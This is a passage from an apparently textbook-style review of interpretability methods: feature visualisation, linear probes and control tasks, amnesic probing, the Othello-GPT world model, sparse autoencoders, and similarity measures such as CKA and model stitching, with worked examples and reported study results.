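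The strongest constraint comes from a second network that has learned what photographs look like. One such network, a generator, turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, so the optimiser can adjust the list instead of the pixels. The results look much more like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts reflect the unit and which come from the generator. DiffExplainer, a 2025 method, searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that strongly activate the unit. Zhou and colleagues object that this limits the pictures to what a prompt can express, while many features inside a network have no obvious verbal description.

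### Why a maximum need not be typical

A single optimised picture may show only one of several patterns that activate a unit. In *Feature Visualization*, the first picture optimised for one unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimised several images together and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. The real photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The same technique showed that another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which makes it a polysemantic neuron. However, rewarding differences can also introduce details unrelated to the unit.

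There is a more basic problem, which remains even if the optimiser finds the true maximum. Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, warns in the blog post *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles* that the likeliest point of a high-dimensional distribution can look completely different from typical samples. To see what this means for feature visualisation, imagine a unit that prefers Gaussian noise, in which each pixel varies independently around mid-grey. Let x1, x2 and so on be the pixels' distances from mid-grey, measured in standard deviations, and suppose the unit's activation is higher for images that are more likely under this kind of noise:

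a(x) = c − ½(x1² + x2² + … + xd²)

where c is a constant. The maximum is where every x is zero, so a perfect feature visualisation of this noise detector would be a flat grey square.

But noise is almost never flat grey. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, d is 10,000. Each squared value averages 1, so the squares add up to about 10,000, and the image lies about 100 standard deviations from flat grey. According to the documentation of Stan, a statistical modelling program, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which puts over 99% of noise images between 98 and 102 standard deviations from the grey one. No single image is more likely than the grey one, but there are so many more speckled images that in practice every sample is speckled. Someone who saw only the maximum would probably conclude that the unit detects blank surfaces.

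A penalty for unnatural images does not remove this problem. Zhou and colleagues show that maximising a(x) − λR(x) amounts to finding the peak of a probability distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The penalty acts as an assumption about which images are likely, but the result is still a peak. They propose drawing samples instead, from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x))

where p(x) describes natural images and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one has the smallest KL divergence from p.

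Zhou and colleagues draw the samples with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step the model estimates what the finished image will look like, and the procedure nudges the image in the direction that would raise the unit's activation for that estimate. They tested this on features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a recent image model. Four people and two AI models rated sets of pictures for 100 randomly selected features, without knowing which method had made them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the human raters gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The pictures from all three methods produced broadly similar activations.

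These ratings measure how clearly the pictures seem to share a meaning, not whether that meaning is correct. The diffusion model tends to produce natural-looking scenes whatever the feature, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss patterns that matter to the network but do not occur in photographs. The raters saw only generated pictures, so the study does not show whether these are more useful than ordinary photographs that activate the feature.

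### Do the pictures help people predict activations?

If someone understands what a unit responds to, they should be able to predict its activation for a new image. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with feature maps across Inception V1, the image classifier that *Feature Visualization* also studied. In their main experiment, ten participants saw reference images that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made by the method in *Feature Visualization*.

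Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs; guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to chance, so the synthetic images were informative, but less so than the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline.

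A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking, and experts did no better than lay people. Accuracy was lower when participants saw only one strongly activating image, but it was still higher with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 64%). In the main experiment, feature maps hand-picked for being easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the suspicion that published pictures come from unusually clear units.

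The test images were photographs, which arguably gave photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to describe how the network behaves on natural inputs. The more important limitation is that they made the task as easy as possible by taking the test images from opposite ends of the activation range. A participant could often succeed by matching the general appearance of the images, without knowing which part caused the activation.

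Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore designed a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit (here, the average over a feature map) and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If synthetic images separate the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them, as *Feature Visualization* argues, they should be especially useful for this task.

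The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers. Each saw either no references or one of four kinds: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. Accuracy was 60% with no references, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with the other three kinds, so the synthetic images had no measurable advantage over photographs.

The 60% score without references shows how well people can do with general knowledge alone. A rule of always keeping the main object in the photograph visible, on the assumption that it matters more than the background, was right 63% of the time. People shown the synthetic images did only about four percentage points better than this rule. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. Accuracy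 varied a lot between units, and people tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

The covered squares all had the same size and shape, so they could not always isolate the part of the photograph that mattered. Both studies also tested only one method on one network. More recent methods might do better, but they would have to beat photographs on a task like this. That is a more demanding test than asking people whether a picture looks clear.

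### Do synthetic images take the same path as photographs?

A synthetic image can strongly activate a unit through a path in the network that photographs rarely activate. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for this in an unmodified Inception V1. They used units in the last layer because each corresponds to a known class. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit captures what the network recognises in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

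For every layer, the researchers compared the activations for two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether the same units have high and low activations for both. They compared pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and photographs paired with the visualisation of their class. They then scaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

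In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored around 0, meaning that the picture for the "cat" unit was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Unusual colours or textures in a synthetic image could explain a mismatch in the earliest layers, but the mismatch extends to middle layers, which researchers often describe as detecting parts of objects. The visualisation therefore shows what can activate the "cat" unit, but not how the network usually gets from a photograph of a cat to that activation.

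The test covers only last-layer units and one method of visualisation, so the result might be different for units in the middle of the network. Passing it wouldn't prove that a visualisation is reliable, since two images can produce similar activations in a layer for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show arbitrary images while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same.

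### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also ask when a viewer can be sure of predicting a unit's activations from its visualisation. They treat the unit as a function f that assigns a number to every input. The viewer gets perfect visualisations (one input where f is highest and one where it is lowest), along with the value of f at both, and has to predict f for other inputs.

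A simple example shows why this is difficult. Take two units, each with two inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x1, x2) = 0.9x1 + 0.1x2

g(x1, x2) = 0.1x1 + 0.9x2

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But for the input (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. A viewer who knows only the visualisations cannot tell which value is right, and the safest guess, 0.5, is off by 0.4 in either case.

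The theorem extends this to much broader classes of functions, including neural networks, piecewise linear functions and functions that only increase. For any function in these classes, and any method of turning visualisations into predictions, another function in the same class has the same visualisations but makes the method wrong by at least half the range between the minimum and maximum activation for at least one input. Guessing halfway between the minimum and maximum is never wrong by more than that, so the visualisations cannot guarantee anything better than the halfway guess. A second theorem shows that they cannot even guarantee that the viewer can tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

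Of the function classes examined, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input allow exact prediction. A viewer who knows in advance that the function changes slowly enough can also tell which extreme an activation is closer to, though not predict the activation accurately.

These worst-case results prove that a visualisation comes with no guarantee, but they do not show how often visualisations mislead in practice. Training may rarely produce the awkward functions that the proof relies on. People also use what they know about dogs, fur and photographs, and their predictions in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues were 82% accurate. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend visualisation for generating hypotheses, though not for confirming them, and always in combination with other methods such as real examples.

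### The BERT illusion

Researchers who study language models rely heavily on real examples. Text consists of separate tokens, so an optimiser can't change a word slightly the way it can change the brightness of a pixel. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) how such examples can mislead. They ran sentences from four datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books, through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They then looked at the sentences that activated individual neurons most.

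A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme within one dataset, but could have a different, equally clear theme in another. Someone who used only one dataset would have arrived at a simple and convincing description of what the neuron encoded that failed on others. The same was true of weighted combinations of neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow part of English. The geometry of BERT's representations also contributes, because sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together. The few sentences furthest along a direction are therefore often similar to one another, even when the direction as a whole encodes nothing simple. In a different dataset, another group of similar sentences may lie furthest along the same direction. The researchers recommended testing any description of a neuron on several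 datasets.

Later researchers have mostly treated the result as a reason to look beyond the top examples. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, and scored the descriptions on randomly chosen passages as well as strongly activating ones. The same year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic judged features from a sparse autoencoder using examples from the whole range of activations. Such sampling would reveal the carpets in the earlier example, but only if the dataset contains carpets. A neuron may still respond to something else in a kind of text that the researchers did not include.

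## Reading information out of a layer with probes and learned dictionaries

In the methods described so far, a researcher picks a unit or direction in the network and looks for inputs that activate it. Probing starts instead with a property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a horse or whether a word is a noun, which the researcher tries to predict from a layer's activations.

### How a linear probe works

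The researcher labels a set of photographs, with y = 1 for those that contain a horse and y = 0 for the rest, runs them through the network and saves the layer's activations h1, h2 and so on. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe turns each list of activations into a score, and logistic regression turns the score into a probability p that the photograph contains a horse:

score = w1h1 + w2h2 + … + b

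p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average of

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is small when p is close to the correct label. The weights define a direction in the layer.

A probe's success on its own training data means very little. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts on a late layer of an image classifier, using 50 photographs with the concept and 50 without it for each probe. The layer has far more activations than there were photographs, and all 148 probes separated their training photographs perfectly. On new photographs, their average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

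The researcher also has to choose the probe's capacity, which is how complicated a function it can learn. A probe with a hidden layer can read properties that a linear one cannot. But Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In the extreme case, the probe could be a whole image classifier attached to the raw pixels.

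### Present, easy to read, or used

The four-input network shows what probes can and cannot recover. Its hidden point is (0,0) when no input is on, (1,0) when exactly one is on and (2,1) when both are. A linear probe can read the property "at least one input is on" perfectly because it equals h1 − h2, although neither unit encodes it alone. No probe, whatever its capacity, can exceed 75% accuracy on whether x1 is on, because (0,1) and (1,0) share a hidden point and the probe must get one of them wrong.

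A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but this is often a weak claim, because the information was already in the input and no layer can add to it. It is more informative to show that the layer makes a property easy to read. For example, a linear probe on the raw inputs can get "exactly one input is on" right in at most three of the four cases, while a linear probe on the hidden layer gets all four. A probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information.

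### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

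| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so most of its extra capacity was used for memorising. Shrinking it to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

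Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may be higher simply because individual words are easier to identify from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the best probe for that task is one that purely memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74% on random tags even though other tests suggested that it could learn little by itself. This is probably because representations encode the identity of each word, which makes even random tags partly readable.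 Low selectivity can therefore reflect the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, a number that increases with the complexity of the probe.

Control tasks are still in use, and they work best when they target a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

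### What the input gives away

Sometimes one can predict the property from the input without any help from the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with a floor, the score that a predictor reaches from a simple description of the input, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows. The probe's result is then the share of the gap that it covers:

share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

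Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that the language model Llama-2 represents the locations of places. For places around the world, linear probes on its largest version explain 91% of the variance in the coordinates, while the spelling of the names alone explains 61%. The probes therefore explain 30 of the 39 percentage points that spelling leaves unexplained, or 77%, which supports the claim. For places within New York City, spelling explains 33%, because many of the names contain a borough or a number. The probes explain 22% to 36%, depending on the size of the model. Since this is at most 3 points more than spelling explains, these scores provide no evidence of a map of the city.

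Garg also re-examined probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only the text of the conversation was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so these results don't show whether the model represents them. But probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers, were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a text-only classifier with the same training was at chance. All these text-only baselines are estimates, and a better text-only classifier would raise them.

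Images contain shortcuts too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected photographs without horses that their horse probe wrongly classified as containing them. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other photographs without horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way, without any examples of the concept, detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two kinds of probe were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions, 0 unrelated ones).

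They conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. The 74% supports this, though perhaps less strongly than it seems. The first probe was trained on real horses and then used to select the second probe's training data, so it may have passed on some information about horses. This selection also accounts for some of the similarity between the directions.

### Amnesic probing

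Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. They train a linear probe and remove its direction from every representation. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new representation is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

A second probe may still detect the property in another direction, so they repeat the procedure until linear probes do no better than chance. They then run the rest of the model on the altered representations and compare the change in its predictions with the change caused by removing the same number of random directions. In BERT, they found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's word predictions depended on the property.

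The result can depend on which directions the probes happen to find. In the four-input network, two different linear probes can detect perfectly whether both inputs are on. One reads h2, which is 1 only in that case, and the other reads 2h1 + h2, which is 5 in that case and at most 2 otherwise. If we remove the direction (2, 1), which the second probe reads, all four outputs stay the same. No probe can then distinguish "both on" from "both off", so the network appears not to depend on the distinction. But if we remove h2, the output for (1,1) changes from 0 to 2, so the network appears to depend on the distinction.

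### The Othello model

The best-known use of probes is on Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million random but legal games. Its only input was the list of moves, with an arbitrary token for each square. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a copy trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves made illegal top predictions only 0.02% of the time.

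Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, while probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7% on the model's seventh layer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the worry that the non-linear probe may have computed the board state itself. The probe cannot have done so entirely on its own, because the same kind of probe had an error rate of over 25% on an untrained network. But it could still have computed the board state by combining partial information from the model.

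To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited that representation. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different disc. They repeated the edit in each later layer, since those layers could still receive information about the original board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors any illegal moves among the predictions and any legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially strong evidence because these boards cannot have appeared in training.

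Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this conclusion resulted from the choice of labels. When they relabelled the discs as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) and "yours", the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

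The four-input network helps to explain the difference. A disc is black when exactly one of "it is mine" and "it is white's turn" is true. No straight line can compute "exactly one", so a linear probe cannot derive black and white from "mine" and the turn, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The probe with a hidden layer therefore did part of the computation itself, although it did not track the flips.

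With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more complicated method left. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a linear board representation even in a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

Garg's re-examination supports the newer account. A predictor that uses who placed each disc but ignores all flips is 80% accurate, better than Garg's linear probe for black and white (74%). The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reaches 99%, closing 92% of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy, which requires information about the flips.

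However, the board does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use simpler rules for late positions, where most of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in these positions, so the model probably uses both the board and the simpler rules.

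It is also unclear how far the result generalises. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recount a finding by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes models that made almost entirely legal moves in Othello but, when trained further on small new tasks, did not generalise in a way consistent with the board. Neither result contradicts the editing experiments, which show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to predict moves in the kind of games it was trained on.

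### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only the properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, needs no labels. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder first calculates how active each feature is:

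f(i) = ReLU(e(i) · (x − b) + c(i))

A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the features:

x̂ = b + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + …

Here d(i) is the direction of feature i, with length 1, e(i) holds the encoder's weights for it, and b and c(i) are constants. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f(1) + f(2) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which favours using few features, and λ sets its strength. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the point (1, 1) in two ways: as the sum of the first two directions, each with activation 1, or as the last direction alone with activation 1.41. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 1.41λ for the second, so training favours the single feature.

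The penalty also makes feature activations too small. If the correct activation is 3, the loss for an activation of f is (3 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several alternatives that avoid this. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

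Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. They used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions because they suspected that the layer stored more features than it had neurons. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) view an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. The encoder's weights detect a feature, while the decoder's direction is what the feature contributes to the activations. The two can differ because a good detector also has to cancel out other features that overlap with the one it detects.

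Researchers then interpret each feature much as they would a neuron, by examining inputs from across the whole range of its activations, and often have a language model write the description. Bricken and colleagues also require that changing the feature's activation affect later layers in a way that fits the description.

Automatic descriptions of features can be wrong or too broad. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that recognised Italian places very well, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not activate on its French translation. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a specialised feature can activate in place of a more general one on some inputs, so an inactive feature does not prove that its property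 is absent.

### Do SAEs beat plain probes?

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, they should make good inputs for a probe, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with 113 classification tasks on the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on up to 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five kinds of probe trained directly on the activations.

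The researchers tested whether SAE probes help someone who already has the other probes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of clean data, SAE probes did best on validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. They gave no meaningful improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. They often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for example when the text was in another language.

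The choice of baseline can explain some of the more favourable results for SAE probes elsewhere. SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of the datasets when both saw only the last token of each text, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every token. The figure fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes every token too. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a study favouring SAE classifiers on Gemma models compared them with last-token baselines, although the studies also differed in other ways.

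*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), also found SAEs uncompetitive at detecting concepts in text. Difference-in-means, which is even simpler than logistic regression, was among the best methods. Its direction is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. This method learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE features depended on existing descriptions, so the comparison partly tests those descriptions.

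Jørgensen and Hansen show that better labels may help, at least for steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. They matched SAE features to the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering on *AxBench* came close to a standard fine-tuning method, but not to simply prompting the model. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

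SAEs did help in the Othello model. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves without labels, using the distance the representation travels between one move and the next. The chance that an illegal move scored higher than a legal one was about 0.68 in the residual stream and 0.75 with the best of eight types of SAE. Several of the eight improved on the residual stream, but picking the best makes the gain look somewhat larger. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both linear probes and SAEs fail on a harder test, which uses combinations of features that were missing from the training data.

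SAEs may be more useful for noticing unexpected things. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar but often didn't match the labels. Many of the sentences where the two differed were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, the majority answer differed from the label in 25% of cases. An ordinary logistic regression could also find such errors, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

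## Comparing the representations of different networks

If we train the same network twice from different random starts, unit 7 may respond to fur in one copy and to wheels in the other, so comparing the copies unit by unit reveals little. We can instead check whether photographs with similar representations in one copy also have similar representations in the other. We can make the same comparison between two layers of one network, two stages of its training, or even an image model and a language model, as long as every photograph has a caption to give the language model.

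### Scores for two arrangements

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two networks. For each network, it lists the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs. The similarity score is the correlation between the two lists. Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting every unit's average. Y is the same kind of table for the other layer. Linear CKA is

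CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. One can get the same number by calculating, for each network, the inner product of every two inputs. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables of inner products, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It ranges from 0 to 1.

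Nearest-neighbour overlap uses even less information. For each input, the researcher finds the k closest inputs in each layer and calculates the share that the two sets have in common, then averages this share over all inputs. If the n inputs of one network are paired with those of the other at random, the expected average is k/(n − 1).

The two small networks that detect "exactly one input is on" have a CKA of only 0.04. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the first network's hidden points (the rows of X) are (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1), and the second network's (the rows of Y) are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0). After centring, ‖YᵀX‖² is 0.125, ‖XᵀX‖ is 2.56 and ‖YᵀY‖ is 1.12, and CKA is the first number divided by the product of the other two.

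Suppose we compare the first network's points with a rotated copy of them. The rotation changes the activations but preserves the distances between points. If R is the rotation, the copy is Y = XR, and YᵀX = RᵀXᵀX. Rotating a table leaves its sum of squares unchanged, so the top and bottom of the formula are both ‖XᵀX‖², and CKA is exactly 1.

Finally, suppose there is a fifth input that both networks place at (10,10), far from the rest:

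| Measure | Four inputs | With the distant fifth input |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (rank correlation) | −0.87 | 0.60 |
| Linear CKA | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The networks' arrangements of the first four inputs differ as much as before, but CKA is now almost 1 because large distances dominate its sums of squares. Layers in real networks can contain such outliers. For example, Ning and colleagues found very long vectors at the first position of a text.

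### Which differences count

Shifting, rotating or uniformly enlarging a representation leaves the CKA, RSA and nearest-neighbour scores unchanged, if RSA and the neighbour search use Euclidean distances. A distortion that keeps the distances in the same order can lower the CKA score but not the other two.

Stretching a representation in one direction is a harder case. In the first small network, we could multiply h2 by 10 and compensate in the next layer with y = h1 − 0.2 × (10h2). The outputs stay the same, but CKA between the old and new hidden layers is 0.82. Older measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are unaffected by such stretching. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unaffected by every reversible linear change cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are input examples. With that many dimensions, a linear map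 can move the points into any arrangement, so every such layer (barring redundant inputs) gets the same score.

Researchers can test a similarity measure by training the same architecture from different random starts and checking whether the measure matches each layer of one copy to the same layer of the other. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA identified the matching layers where the CCA measures failed. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also describes this result.

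In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite test, on models that ought to count as equivalent. They trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and rebuild it, on what amounted to unlimited data. A reversible linear map converts any one of these models' representations into any other's. Even so, none of 500 pairs met their standard for agreement on CKA, a score of at least 0.99, or their standard for neighbours. When training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the pairs agreed reliably. A CKA score below 1 may therefore reflect a detail of training that doesn't affect what the models can do.

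### Joining two networks

Model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher runs the first few layers of network A, passes the result through a small new layer, and feeds it into the remaining layers of network B. The researcher trains only the new layer, using either the correct labels or B's own outputs. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible up to a map that the new layer can learn, usually a linear map plus a constant. Stitching therefore ignores differences in stretching as well as rotation. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) stresses that the new layer should have very low capacity, so that it aligns the representations without improving the model.

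Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones.

Good performance by a stitched network does not prove that the two original networks' representations match. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used a joining layer to connect small image networks at layers that were far apart. The combined network could be highly accurate if the layer in the first network came later than the one in the second. They suspect that the joining layer produces a representation different from the one the second network normally uses, but which leads to similar outputs.

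This can happen even in the small networks. The second network's output is h1 + h2, the sum of its hidden values. If the joining layer computes h1 − 2h2 from the first network's hidden values and passes the second network that result and a zero, every output is correct. But no joining layer could recreate the second network's hidden points, because the first network maps (0,1) and (1,0) to the same hidden point.

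### Scores between unrelated layers

A score means little until we know what unrelated layers would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, generated pairs of random representations that had nothing to do with each other. CKA should have been 0, but it rose with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues give a formula for its average when the inputs are paired at random:

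average CKA = √(pA × pB) / (n − 1)

Here pA and pB are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the two layers spread their variance. With 1,024 inputs and 500 effective dimensions in each layer, the average is 0.49. For nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10, the corresponding average is 0.01, regardless of how wide the layers are.

Depth also raises scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and so more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairing between inputs many times and recalculating the score each time, repeating the search for the best layers. If c is the value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, a score s becomes (s − c) / (1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

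The precision of a similarity estimate also depends on the number of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models stabilised only with about 10,000 photographs, and that a version more sensitive to small distances needed 30,000.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

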